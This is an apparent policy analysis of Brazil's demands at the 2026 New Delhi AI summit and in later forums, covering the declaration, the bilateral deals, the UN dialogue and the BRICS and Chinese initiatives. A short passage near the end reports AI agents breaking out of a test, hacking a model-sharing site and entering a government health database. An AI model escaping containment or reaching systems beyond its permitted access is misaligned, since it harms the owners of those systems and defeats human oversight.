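Görgen writes that "it is known" that Lula was reluctant to sign because the text mentioned neither multilateralism nor the UN, and that Brazil endorsed it "at the last minute". He gives no source for this. Dias later wrote that Lula had been reluctant "according to a report by CircleID", a website that publishes contributed commentary. That report is Görgen's article, so Dias does not independently confirm the claim.

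Görgen is better placed than most commentators to know what happened. He is a federal civil servant who advises Brazil's Ministry of Development, Industry, Trade and Services on digital questions and international affairs, and Lawfare's *James Görgen* also lists him as an adviser there. He could easily have heard something from colleagues who travelled with the president. But the foreign ministry, rather than his own, briefed the press on the declaration, and there is no sign that he took part in the negotiations. In the same article, he misdated the declaration's adoption to the day India joined Pax Silica and misdescribed some of the pact's contents. His account therefore needs a second source, which is hard to find in Portuguese or English.

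Some of the circumstances fit his account. Lula had publicly asked for UN leadership, so he is unlikely to have liked a declaration without it. India also gained more than a dozen endorsers between Friday, when Vaishnaw had a little over 70, and Saturday evening, and Brazil may have been among them. But anyone who had heard the speech and read the declaration could have guessed that Lula was unhappy, so Görgen's sentence could be a guess.

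Other evidence points weakly the other way. On Friday Brazil's ambassador to India, Kenneth da Nobrega, praised the summit as a historic event for the Global South, according to Devdiscourse's *AI Impact Summit 2026*. But ambassadors usually praise their hosts, especially the day before a state visit. In the transcript published by Planalto, neither Lula nor the seven journalists who questioned him on Sunday mentioned the declaration, so any doubts he had were not yet a public controversy.

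His silence also has an innocent explanation. He told the reporters that he and Modi had avoided "any issue that could generate controversy between us". If that was true of the whole visit, he did not press Modi in person about the UN, even though Modi was the only leader who could have reopened the text.

Lula very likely disliked the declaration, but it is not known whether he hesitated to endorse it. If he nearly refused, he would have been using his signature as leverage rather than just complaining about a result he had accepted.

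Brazil had good reasons to endorse the text anyway. Lula was due to meet Modi on Saturday, and Correia reported that the two governments planned to sign eight agreements during the visit. Refusing the declaration on the same day would have seriously insulted the host over a document that required nothing of Brazil. The declaration also leaves Brazil free to seek rules at the UN.

Brazil could, however, have endorsed the declaration while publishing a short note regretting the absence of the UN. The EU reportedly did something similar, endorsing the declaration while holding back on the parts it disliked. Brazil doesn't seem to have published such a note. Doing so would have had little downside, and it would have prevented the argument about what Lula privately thought.

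### Company heads inside, campaigners outside

Civil society groups separately complained about whom the summit was for. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) says civil society "was not permitted to attend" when leaders and chief executives met on 19 February, the day Modi and Lula spoke. It describes the summit's lasting image as Modi holding hands with a row of mostly American chief executives, all of them men.

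Hickok and colleagues also give India some credit. The organisers set up expert groups before the summit, accredited civil society events and put some of these on the main programme. One event that Hickok and colleagues helped to run brought together more than 400 people from universities, campaign groups, companies and governments. Campaigners had more access than at Bletchley Park, but they had no way to get anything from those discussions into the official results. The organisers "granted" inclusion, they write, and the groups had no chance to negotiate it.

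*What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports that the summit's dates coincided with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away. It also reports that the only all-women panel got the last slot on the last day, in a distant room. On that panel, Alondra Nelson, a former director of the White House science office, said it was a paradox that the summit was open to the general public but closed to campaigners when the most powerful guests were there.

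Alanoca and Okolo argue that if companies do most of the talking about "sovereignty", the word comes to mean buying their products with a local label, and nobody in the room objects. Their worry is reasonable, and Kratsios's definition of sovereignty as owning and using the best technology is close to what they fear. The worry also applies to Brazil's agenda, because groups such as Data Privacy Brasil would have backed Lula on data and market power.

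Even so, the closed meeting between chief executives and leaders on 19 February can't explain the declaration, because the phrase "industry-led voluntary measures" was in the draft nine days earlier. If companies shaped the text, they did so before the meeting, through governments or the working groups, and there is no public record of how. Campaigners who want more influence next time would gain more from a chance to comment on the drafts in January than from a seat in the room with the leaders.

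### The case that Brazil lost little

India wanted a declaration that both Washington and Beijing would endorse, and it got one, which MLex called a "diplomatic victory". If that required leaving out the UN, Brazil arguably could not have prevented it. On its own, Brazil could offer India less than the United States could, and there was little doubt that it would sign.

A host's declaration is also a poor measure of any one guest's influence. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the opening ceremony that AI must not depend on "the whims of a few billionaires", according to the United Nations in India's *UN chief concludes four-day India visit after AI Impact Summit address* (2026). The declaration still does not mention the UN's work on AI. It also omits "inclusivity", the word Modi himself favoured, so Lula's failure to obtain "multilateralism" is weak evidence that Brazil's agenda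 was sidelined.

Lula was also not alone in worrying about dependence on a few suppliers. DGA Group reports that President Macron said France and India did not want to depend on a "totally U.S." or "totally Chinese" model. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, wanted middle powers to act as a bridge between the Global North and South. Neither leader was endorsing Brazil's plan for the UN, but Brazil's view of the problem had more support at the summit than the declaration suggests.

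This argument is mostly right, but it does more to explain Brazil's defeat than to disprove it. Brazil asked for the UN to lead, and its closest partner in the Global South wrote a text that left the UN out. The wish to include Washington also does not explain all the other omissions. The United States might have refused any text that called for UN leadership, but it is less clear that it would have refused one over the words "developing countries".

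Leaving the UN out of summit texts also does longer-term harm, because each omission makes the next a little easier to defend as normal practice. DFRLab warns that summits and UN bodies may develop "in isolation rather than in concert", each producing its own principles and tools. The BRICS leaders had warned against this in Rio.

"Sidelined" is therefore a fair description of what happened to Brazil's main demands in the declaration, but it wrongly suggests that Lula made his case in New Delhi and the other leaders then dismissed it. They never took a decision on it, because the draft contained nothing for them to decide. For the same reason, the 92 endorsements are almost no evidence of how many governments agree with Brazil. Both China, which in Rio had backed UN leadership, and the United States, which rejects it, endorsed the declaration.

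## What the cooperation has delivered

The New Delhi Declaration did not require anyone to share chips, data or money, but governments could still agree to do so. Brazil and India signed eight agreements on 21 February, the day the declaration came out, and the summit's working groups produced several voluntary platforms to help poorer countries use AI. Nine months is long enough to find partners, name a budget or start a pilot project, though not to build a data centre.

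The largest sums announced that week were for India. Two Indian conglomerates made the pledges, Reliance for $110 billion over seven years and Adani for $100 billion by 2035, according to Singh and colleagues. Nolan judged the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments", but it offered little investment to governments such as Uganda's or Ghana's.

### The Brazil–India agreements

Lula announced at the signing that trade between Brazil and India passed $15 billion in 2025, up 25% in a year. He and Modi had already agreed to aim for $20 billion by 2030, and he now wanted $30 billion, according to Planalto's *President Lula's Press Statement during the State Visit to India* (2026). Planalto's *An encounter between India and Brazil is a meeting of superlatives* (2026) reports that Modi kept to the lower figure, promising more than $20 billion within five years.

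The $20 billion trade target is modest, requiring growth of about 6% a year. Two more years like 2025 would be enough to pass it. Reaching $30 billion by 2030 would require growth of about 15% a year. Neither figure is a good measure of cooperation on AI, because the two countries mostly trade goods such as crude oil, sugar, vegetable oil, diesel and medicines.

The agreement closest to the summit's subject is the Digital Partnership for the Future, which Lula called the first of its kind for Brazil. The Indian foreign ministry classifies it as a "Joint Declaration/Action Plan" in a summary reproduced by New Kerala (2026). The partnership covers digital public infrastructure, high-performance computing, quantum technology and blockchain, and promotes the India Stack, which combines Aadhaar, instant payments and data-sharing rules. The summary includes no budget, deadline or responsible institution.

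Modi was slightly more specific, mentioning a planned Centre of Excellence for Digital Public Infrastructure in Brazil and naming AI and supercomputing as priorities, according to PMO India (2026). There was no clear sign by December that the centre had opened.

Brazil has little use for the India Stack because it already has Pix for payments, a government login that most adults use, and its own system for sharing bank records. Supercomputing could matter more. If Brazilian researchers could book time on Indian machines, and Indians on Brazilian ones, each side would get some compute without buying it from an American cloud company. But so far the two governments have named supercomputing as a subject of cooperation and published little about how it would work.

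Existing committees will probably run the partnership. IMPRI's *India–Brazil Strategic Partnership (2026)* lists a cyber dialogue that first met in Brasília in November 2025 and a joint commission on science and technology that was due to meet in India in August 2026. It is unclear whether the commission met or what it decided about AI. Inter-American Dialogue's *AI in the Global South* summarises a webinar in which Luanna Roncaratti of Brazil's management ministry said the country also has roughly 30 cooperation agreements with other governments and institutions. Officials can't give all of them equal attention, and agreements without a budget or a deadline are easy to postpone.

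The minerals agreement looks more substantial because India badly wants access to Brazil's reserves, which are the largest after China's according to Correio Braziliense's *Brasil e Índia fecham parceria estratégica* (2026). But it is a memorandum of understanding, which normally records what two governments intend and doesn't oblige either to buy or sell anything. Arab News' *India signs critical minerals pact with Brazil* (2026) reports that the Indian foreign ministry expects the agreement to promote exploration, research and technology transfer, and to let India learn from Brazil's experience in processing and recycling.

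That last benefit could conflict with Lula's demand that Brazil process its own minerals. The reported terms leave open whether the new plants would be in Brazil. If Indian companies instead learn Brazilian methods and refine the ore in India, Brazil would go back to exporting it unprocessed.

The agreement is also less about AI than its timing, a day after India joined Pax Silica, might suggest. Rare earths are used mainly in magnets for motors, wind turbines and electronics. A Brazilian supply could protect Indian carmakers from the next Chinese export restriction, but it would not give either country any GPUs. India also has other partners for protecting its supply. Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reported that the American-led group India belongs to turned in November to protecting critical minerals.

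### The Open Planetary Intelligence Network

During the state visit, Brazil and India also launched the Open Planetary Intelligence Network (OPIN), which would use digital public infrastructure for climate work in developing countries. COP30's *Brazil and India launch the Open Planetary Intelligence Network* lists early disaster warnings, emissions monitoring, and payments to small farmers who adopt climate-friendly methods.

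The farm payments show how the parts could work together. A land registry identifies the farm and its owner, satellite images show whether the trees are still standing, and an instant payment system sends the money. Brazil has all three. Its Rural Environmental Registry records farm boundaries and protected forest, and Pix, its instant payment system, can pay almost anyone with a phone. A country that has only the satellite images would need to build the other two parts, and help from Brazil and India would be useful there.

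But the registry, Pix and the International Solar Alliance, whose digital work the launch text also cites, are all years older than OPIN. OPIN itself had invited partners and assigned one official to find them, Túlio Andrade of the Brazilian team that presided over the 2025 UN climate conference. Brazil was due to hand that presidency to Turkey in November 2026, and it is unclear who would take over his task. OPIN doesn't seem to have announced a third member, a budget or a first project.

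### The Charter and the two Commons

The declaration mentions the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI first among the summit's voluntary schemes. According to the version published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, the Charter aims to promote access to "foundational AI resources", such as compute, datasets and models. Derechos Digitales summarises it as guidance on digital inclusion, neglected languages, open technical standards and skills. The group objects that the Charter's first goal is to build AI capacity, without regard to the effects on workers, human rights or the environment.

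Singh and colleagues report that 25 countries and international organisations endorsed the Charter, compared with 92 for the declaration. The gap is odd because neither text is binding. Perhaps some governments had too little time to consider the Charter, or thought that taking note of it in the declaration was enough. The Charter is a set of principles, with no machines or staff. There is no public report of a government receiving chips, data or money because of it.

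India originally had larger plans for the Global AI Impact Commons. TelecomLive's *India keen on global repository of AI use cases, 'AI commons'* reports that in 2025 Abhishek Singh, who runs the national AI programme, said the project would include compute and that India favoured a worldwide funding facility. Just before the summit, he described the project as "creating a repository of use cases for AI in key sectors", according to The Decoder's *At New Delhi summit India pushes for a global AI commons*. The plan no longer included compute or the fund, both of which would have required money.

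The repository exists as a public website that anyone can read without joining. It came out of the summit's working group on economic growth, whose Indian chair was Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, according to IndiaAI's *AI for Economic Growth & Social Good*. Each entry uses a standard format to describe an AI system already in use, including its results, its partners, and the money, equipment and staff that another country would need to copy it. This is useful because many public AI projects work in a trial but never get any further, often because nobody worked out the running costs.

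Singh and colleagues give the example of Adalat AI, software that transcribes hearings in Indian courts. The entry attributes its success partly to modest equipment needs and a shared common-law tradition, which would make it easy to copy in parts of Africa, where organisations are already piloting it. But the Commons was only weeks old when Singh and colleagues wrote, so it can hardly have caused the pilots.

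They also warn that the site will become an unreliable archive unless it has permanent staff, an institution behind it and stable funding. The site doesn't seem to have published usage figures or an example of a government that adopted a system after finding it there.

The Trusted AI Commons is the planned collection of testing tools. It would also hold good practices and benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems, according to a May 2026 brief by South Centre, a Geneva think tank that developing countries set up. A small regulator could use the collection to check a chatbot for errors or bias without writing its own tests. By December there was no sign of a host, a list of participants or a regulator using it.

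Some of those tests may come from companies instead. The AI developers that signed commitments in New Delhi promised better evaluation in neglected languages, and South Centre expects them to report their progress through the Hiroshima AI Process, an existing voluntary scheme. This would help a ministry choose between two American models if the companies test its language and publish the results even when they are poor.

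### India and the ITU pilot

The most visible activity since the summit has been with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency that sets standards for communications networks. IANS's *India partners as pilot country with ITU to bridge AI gap* (2026) reports that India is one of ten pilot countries in the ITU's AI for Good Lab, alongside others from Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Gulf. India and the ITU held a workshop for the Lab on 9 October. Participants discussed which sectors should adopt AI first and how the pilot countries could share what they learn. They also reached a common understanding of what an AI sandbox requires, meaning a controlled setting in which developers can test a system for fairness and safety before the public relies on it.

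An agreed description of a sandbox is a small result after eight months, but a useful one if the pilot countries build the sandbox. A UN agency is organising this practical work, which is a little awkward for India's approach because the declaration India drafted does not name the UN.

India brings to the Lab its experience of sharing compute, but IANS reports no offer of compute to other countries. India may have little to spare. In February Modi promised a large expansion within six months, but in October the communications minister, Jyotiraditya Scindia, still cited roughly the same number of GPUs, "more than 38,000", with another 20,000 on the way. Unless he used an old figure, the expansion is late and India is far from the 100,000 that Singh and colleagues give as its target for the end of 2026. A government that far behind will find it hard to justify to its own start-ups sending some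 of the new chips to countries such as Uganda.

### What Uganda would get

Uganda is a good test because it told the summit that it did not have enough infrastructure. Suppose its courts want software to transcribe hearings, since many judges still write down testimony by hand. Adalat AI is a sensible model because Uganda, like India, inherited the common law from Britain, and its higher courts work in English. The table shows what each instrument would contribute.

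| Instrument | What the Ugandan courts could get | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | A principle to cite when asking donors for help | None |
| Global AI Impact Commons | An account of what the Indian system needed and achieved | None |
| Trusted AI Commons | Tests for errors and bias, once somebody provides them | None |
| ITU pilot | Advice on safe trials, and more if Uganda is one of the ten countries | None reported |
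| Open Planetary Intelligence Network | Nothing for courts, but perhaps flood warnings for other ministries | None |
| Brazil–India agreements | Nothing directly, as Uganda is not a party | None |

This project needs very little compute, so the last column is less damning than it looks. Many witnesses speak Luganda or another local language, so engineers would have to adapt an open-weight speech model to their language. Volunteers have already recorded several hundred hours of Luganda for Common Voice, a free collection of speech run by the non-profit Mozilla. Adapting the model might take eight rented GPUs three days, which would cost about $1,700 at $3 an hour for each GPU. The finished model could run on a server in the courthouse, so sensitive testimony would not have to leave the country.

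The courts would spend far more on microphones, maintenance and staff, including engineers to adapt the software, clerks to correct its mistakes and someone to decide what happens when a transcript is wrong. For a project like this, a good account of the Indian experience may be more useful than donated chips.

If Uganda wants a national computing centre where its universities and companies can train their own models, however, none of the six instruments provides money to build or run it. Singh and colleagues put the cost of building data centres in India at $7 per watt, among the lowest in the world. At that price, a one-megawatt centre would cost $7 million. The several hundred high-end GPUs it would hold might cost another $20 million, and Uganda would also have to pay for power and staff every year.

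In New Delhi, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a $3 billion Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. Split equally among 100 countries, it would give each $30 million, roughly enough for one such computing centre if the country spent nothing on skills or data. But Guterres was asking governments for the money, and a country that wants chips sooner will have to buy them. If Uganda accepted the American export offer that Brookings describes, it would be returning to the suppliers it hoped to depend on less.

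### Does sharing reduce dependence?

*What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means* (Chandrasekhar and Ávila, 2026) argues that the declaration's support for shared resources is at best symbolic, and that at worst small countries will spend money on open datasets and software that the largest AI companies then use for free inside closed products. Common Voice illustrates the problem. Its licence lets a Ugandan court use the Luganda recordings without asking permission, but Google can use them on the same terms and has far more computing power.

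Chandrasekhar and Ávila would not solve this by closing the datasets. Some newer licences require anyone who reuses a community's data to provide money for its upkeep or access to infrastructure in return. They also think that a repository becomes a commons only when its contributors have a say in how it is run. By that standard, the Impact Commons is a useful library of case studies rather than a commons.

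They compare the summit with recent trade agreements, including those between the United States and India and between the EU and Mercosur, which oblige governments to protect data flows and trade secrets but contain no real commitments to transfer technology. Governments can evidently write binding rules about the digital economy, but in New Delhi they chose not to write any about sharing technology.

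India responds that waiting would hurt developing countries. Kirti Vardhan Singh, one of its junior foreign ministers, told a UN meeting in July that the Global South must close its "glaring capacity gaps" before it can take a meaningful part in governing AI, according to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026). Although Derechos Digitales criticized the summit, it welcomed the chance the event gave developing countries to sign technology agreements with each other. A court that can have usable transcripts next year has no reason to wait for an AI treaty, which could take a decade.

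Part of the disagreement is about what dependence means. At the Inter-American Dialogue webinar, Beatriz Vasconcellos, an official in Lula's office, divided AI sovereignty into control of data, operations, technology and governance. The Ugandan courts would do well on the first two, because they would keep the testimony in their own building and run the system themselves. They would still rely on foreign chips and someone else's speech model, and would gain no influence over international rules. Shared tools therefore reduce dependence for a particular service, and matter most for the modest services that poor governments are most likely to need, but they do very little about the concentration of chips and frontier models that Lula complained of.

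The summit deserves only a little credit for this, however. Adalat AI, Common Voice and the open-weight models all existed before it, and Uganda could have combined them without it. The summit added a catalogue that may help officials find such resources. Robyn Scott of Apolitical, a training company for public servants, told the same webinar that cooperation among developing countries on institutions and skills was still largely untapped, and nothing announced since has clearly changed that.

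The catalogue could be made more useful at little cost. Singh and colleagues suggest also including projects that failed, harmed people or quietly shut down. If the catalogue lists only successes, every system in it looks worth copying, but a ministry that can afford only one AI project needs to know which ones other governments regretted.

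## Where Brazil's demands went after New Delhi

Lula went to New Delhi seeking digital sovereignty, limits on big tech and UN leadership on AI. Diplomats took up parts of this agenda at other meetings in 2026, which differed widely in who could take part and what could be decided there.

| Forum | Who can take part | Can it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 UN members, plus companies, campaigners and researchers | No |
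| UN Security Council | 15 members, five of them with a veto | Yes, every UN member, if nine vote in favour and nobody uses a veto |
| BRICS | Eleven members | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Countries that sign its founding agreement | Its own members at most |
| India's meeting of like-minded Global South countries | Governments that India invites | No |
| The AI summits | Governments that the host invites | No |

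Only the Security Council could impose AI rules on every country, and the United States has a veto there. In 2026 Brazil could realistically hope for better wording, more allies and perhaps some money.

### The UN Dialogue and its scientists

In 2024 a UN report found that 118 countries took part in none of the major AI governance initiatives, while seven developed countries took part in all of them, according to UN DESA's *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance*. That autumn governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, which included a non-binding commitment to create two UN bodies for AI. The General Assembly set them up in August 2025.

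The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who summarise research on AI's risks and benefits. They serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, so they don't represent their governments. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments and other participants discuss cooperation but adopt no rules.

According to the South Centre, the Assembly approved the panel's members on 12 February 2026, a week before Lula's speech, by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against. The vote is stronger evidence that governments support the UN's work on AI than the New Delhi Declaration is that they oppose it, because governments in New York had a real choice. But 72 countries did not vote, and appointing scientists does not commit any country to UN rules.

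The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. All 193 member states could have come, and the United Nations counts delegations from 163 countries, a wider range than India attracted in February. More than 60 ministers attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) describe the Dialogue as the first AI forum where all 193 member states sat down with companies and civil society, although not all of them attended.

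The panel presented a preliminary report that supports much of Lula's diagnosis. It estimates that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. It attributes the gap between countries to unequal capacity to influence how AI develops, as well as to unequal access. The panel's co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence.

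Lula had complained in February that the UN produces excellent diagnoses without a remedy. The panel deliberately offered no remedy, and it was probably right. If it had told governments to regulate Google, Washington would have had an easy reason to dismiss its figures.

Rita Orji, who led the panel's work on human rights and democracy, came close to a recommendation anyway. She told delegates that removing false posts was not enough and that governance must also cover the systems that target users and amplify content, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. Lula makes much the same argument about algorithms, but Brazil's senators weakened that part of their AI bill.

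The American position had softened slightly, at least in practice. In September 2025, the day before the UN launched the Dialogue, the United States opposed every multilateral initiative on AI governance. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, this cast doubt on the Dialogue's future. In July, however, Washington took part through Katie Strickland, a senior adviser at the White House science office, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty. Sending an adviser was a way to monitor the Dialogue without giving it much standing.

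### Who else made Brazil's case

How many other governments repeated Brazil's arguments in Geneva is a better test of its influence than anything its own diplomats said there.

The argument for governing AI through the UN drew support. Algeria's minister, Sid Ali Zerrouki, called the UN the most legitimate and inclusive platform for AI governance. The Group of 77 and China, a negotiating group of more than 130 developing countries, welcomed "an emerging United Nations architecture for AI governance" in a statement that Uruguay delivered. Brazil, India and Indonesia all belong to the group, so India was associated with a statement praising the UN's AI work less than five months after it had kept that work out of its own declaration.

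A few leaders also wanted more than voluntary principles. Eswatini's prime minister, Russell Dlamini, asked for rules "that can be audited" and for remedies that people can use. Luxembourg's prime minister, Luc Frieden, would accept binding international rules where voluntary ones fall short, though his example was military AI, which was not the main subject of Lula's speech. Mohamed al-Menfi of Libya came close to Lula's position when he compared data to natural resources and said Africans would not let others exploit it without sharing the benefits.

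The Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity Building, which China and Zambia lead, used the strongest language on sovereignty. Speaking for the group, Zambia's ambassador said that every country may choose its own path and protect its "technological sovereignty", and that AI suppliers should obey the laws of the countries where people use their products. The group also wanted the UN to have a central role in coordinating development cooperation. These positions cover most of what Lula asked for in New Delhi.

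The same statement urged governments not to use "unilateral economic measures" that break international law. Diplomats usually use this phrase to mean American sanctions and export controls. Brazil has faced American tariffs and may well sympathise, but the wording would put off European governments that might otherwise support the rules Brazil wants for big tech.

Indonesia had different priorities. According to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, its minister, Meutya Hafid, asked for cloud and computing resources, help with AI in local languages and voluntary funding. She said that one set of rules for everyone would be neither realistic nor fair, and ended with the slogan "capacity before compliance". If other governments take the slogan literally, global rules will have to wait until poorer countries have data centres and trained staff, which could take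 a very long time.

Many of them seem to agree with her about the order. Before the Dialogue, the organisers ran six months of consultations and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group that put capacity-building first, while most of the others put safety first. Lula also wants help with infrastructure, but he went to New Delhi to argue mainly about power. A minister whose country has almost no compute can agree with him and still use a three-minute speech to ask for servers.

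Even the requests for money were cautious. The Group of 77, the Group of Friends and Indonesia all asked for "voluntary" financing. This was presumably realistic, since no rich country would accept a compulsory contribution, but it meant developing countries were asking for the same kind of promise that critics had found weak in New Delhi.

### What the co-chairs wrote down

The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the Dialogue. In their summary, they found "emerging convergence" on AI's promise for development, the gaps between countries, human rights and the need for cooperation, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They described the UN as "a distinctive convening platform". Bringing people together is a smaller role than the leadership Lula wanted for the UN, but a larger one than it got in New Delhi.

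The four areas of convergence include neither digital sovereignty nor limits on the largest companies. The co-chairs wrote that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone, a position Google could easily accept.

If the discussion moves to the UN, a minister who wants limits on cloud providers will find those companies well represented there too. On 2 July the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, helped launch the AI for Good Global Commission, whose roughly 44 members include the presidents of Rwanda and Nigeria and executives from companies such as Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The commission's stated priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, and connecting them would be hard without companies.

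One Brazilian idea did come up in Geneva. Jason Pielemeier of the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of companies, campaigners and academics, told the Dialogue that everyone setting up an AI forum should follow the São Paulo principles, which set out how governments should consult everyone else. The principles came out of NETmundial, which Brazil revived in 2024. Pielemeier was therefore praising Brazil's contribution to multistakeholder governance, whereas its president had put the emphasis on states.

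### What campaigners wanted from the UN

Two campaign networks, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, came much closer to Lula's attack on big tech than most governments did. Three days before the Dialogue, they argued that people in the Global South supply the minerals, land, water and badly paid labour behind AI but have no power over it, and that the many earlier summits had failed to deal with this (APC, *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum*, 2026).

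They asked the Dialogue to end "AI extractivism", tackle corporate impunity, design fairer rules for data and invest in public compute. They also wanted "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from the 1992 climate convention. Under it, every country has to act, but rich ones have to do more because they caused most of the emissions and can better afford the cost.

The principle is harder to apply to AI. Most of the duties would presumably fall on the United States and China, which have the most compute. But China negotiates alongside the developing countries at the UN and has always resisted being treated as a rich country. Climate negotiators have argued about China's status for more than thirty years, and AI negotiators would face the same dispute.

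Data Privacy Brasil, whose director had criticised India's closeness to Washington, agreed on a set of priorities with the Alliance before going to Geneva. Campaigners were happier with their treatment there than in New Delhi. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*, several coalitions praised the co-chairs for bringing different groups into the Dialogue, but also listed gaps and proposed changes for the second session. Despite the better access, the four areas of convergence did not include their demands on corporate power.

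### Limits on companies that governments do accept

Child protection is the exception. Indonesia now requires high-risk platforms to bar children under 16, and Hafid told the Dialogue that platforms had reportedly deactivated five million accounts in five months. The rule seriously restricts some of the world's largest companies, even though the government's slogan puts compliance second. Brazil passed its own law to protect children online in 2025, while its AI bill was stalled.

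The rich democracies moved in the same direction. At their June summit in Évian, France, the G7 leaders called for companies to make digital services safe for minors by design, and for governments to act together against AI-generated images of child abuse. They wanted compatible rules instead of isolated national ones. Brazil, India and the heads of several AI companies attended as guests. In Geneva, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge, and the co-chairs singled out children in their summary.

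Brazil could learn from this. A general demand to curb big tech divides governments along familiar lines, but few politicians will defend a chatbot that harms a child. A child-safety rule also sets a precedent, because a company that has to check its users' ages or change its recommendations for minors can no longer say that this is technically impossible. But Lula's complaints about data and market power go much further, and there is no equally popular way to present them.

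### Open-source AI at the BRICS summit

India hosted the BRICS leaders in New Delhi in mid-September. On the second day, President Xi Jinping offered to lead a BRICS community for open-source AI, help members build and use language models, and hold training courses. Deng (2026) reported the offer in *China, India share objective interests in AI co-op*, written for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Xi also wanted a shared cloud platform for the group's digital economy.

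In their 2025 Rio statement, the leaders had asked for open-source AI and wider sharing of technology. Xi offered to supply both. He did not take up their other main request, for UN-centred governance, and free models would not help regulate companies. His offer therefore addresses little of Brazil's agenda beyond sovereignty.

The two halves of the offer would also affect sovereignty in opposite ways. A ministry keeps any model it has downloaded, but if it moves its services to a shared cloud, it will depend on the cloud's operator. If the operator is a Chinese company, China will be able to shut those services down.

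The Indian Express noted that the proposal could give developing countries an alternative to closed American systems, while the Times of India suggested that Chinese-led platforms would raise worries about security and dependence. Sagar Vishnoi, who runs an Indian technology think tank, had warned before the summit that replacing Western suppliers with others would not amount to sovereignty. Even Deng, writing for a paper that usually promotes Chinese diplomacy, quoted a Chinese scholar who expected political mistrust to delay joint projects.

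Brazil has fewer reasons to be suspicious, as it has no border dispute with China. An open-source community would suit Brazilian universities, which could adapt models to Portuguese and share them with Angola and Mozambique. But Chinese companies could stop releasing open models. Tanner and colleagues summarise a July meeting where experts thought China had helped poorer countries more through open models than through diplomatic promises, but also saw commercial pressure pushing Chinese companies to release models more selectively.

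### China's own organisation

China had meanwhile been setting up the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and Chinese officials present it as a place for countries to work together on innovation. Its headquarters are provisionally in Shanghai. At the World AI Conference there in July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it.

In *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*, Chen (2026) reports that Beijing also made a broader offer of training and infrastructure and sought more influence over global rules. Part of its audience was in no hurry to regulate. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, told the conference that "governance is not about regulating at the very beginning" and that countries first had to be able to seize the opportunities.

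The experts whom Tanner and colleagues summarise were unimpressed with the new body. They noted that it had no Western participants and few African ones, that its high-level signatories were mostly large emerging economies, and that it offered no clear commitments. Tanner and colleagues don't name the 29 countries. Their description would fit Brazil, India or Indonesia, but it doesn't show that any of them signed.

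Lula said in February that no such organisation could replace a universal UN, and membership figures so far support that view. The Shanghai organisation's 29 countries are about 15% of the UN's membership, and Pax Silica had 24 signatories in June. Neither superpower has attracted close to the 163 delegations that went to Geneva. But founding governments may get a say in the Shanghai organisation's rules that later members won't have, so Brazil could lose influence over those rules by staying out on principle.

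### New York in September

AI came up in 128 of 194 speeches at the UN General Assembly in late September, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Common themes included control, accountability and fair access, all of which appear in Lula's speeches.

Recent accidents were drawing attention away from Brazil's demands. In July a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. On 23 September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. The same day the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control.

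This helps Brazil's argument that AI needs international rules, since an agent can attack a database in any country. It does less for Brazil's particular concerns, because a treaty on runaway agents could leave the ownership of data and data centres unchanged. A very strict treaty might favour the few companies that can afford to comply.

Kratsios of the White House told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Yet the United States had reached a narrow agreement with China on AI incidents, so it evidently can make international commitments about AI when it wants something in return. China is the only other country with comparable systems, and Brazil had no part in the agreement.

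The same week, India held its own High Level Meeting of Like-Minded Global South Countries and Friends, chaired by its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar. He called for closer cooperation and said AI must not create new divides, according to Hindustan Times' *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar tells Global South* (2026). Lula would agree with that position, but it is general enough that Kratsios might also accept it.

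India wants to speak for the Global South, but the meeting's format suggests it wants to do so on an agenda it can control. Nearly every developing country already belongs to the Group of 77, where the chair rotates and India is one of more than 130 members. At a meeting of "like-minded" countries, India decides which countries qualify. This fits how it ran the February summit, and Brazil can take part as long as it doesn't expect to write the text.

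### Lula's re-election

For much of the year it was uncertain whether Brazil would keep making these demands. In the first round of the presidential election on 4 October, Flávio Bolsonaro, a son of the former president, finished ahead of Lula by about 47% to 45% of valid votes. Lula won the runoff on 25 October with 51.79% to 48.21%, according to Xinhua's *Lula declares victory in Brazil's presidential runoff; Flavio Bolsonaro refuses to concede* (2026).

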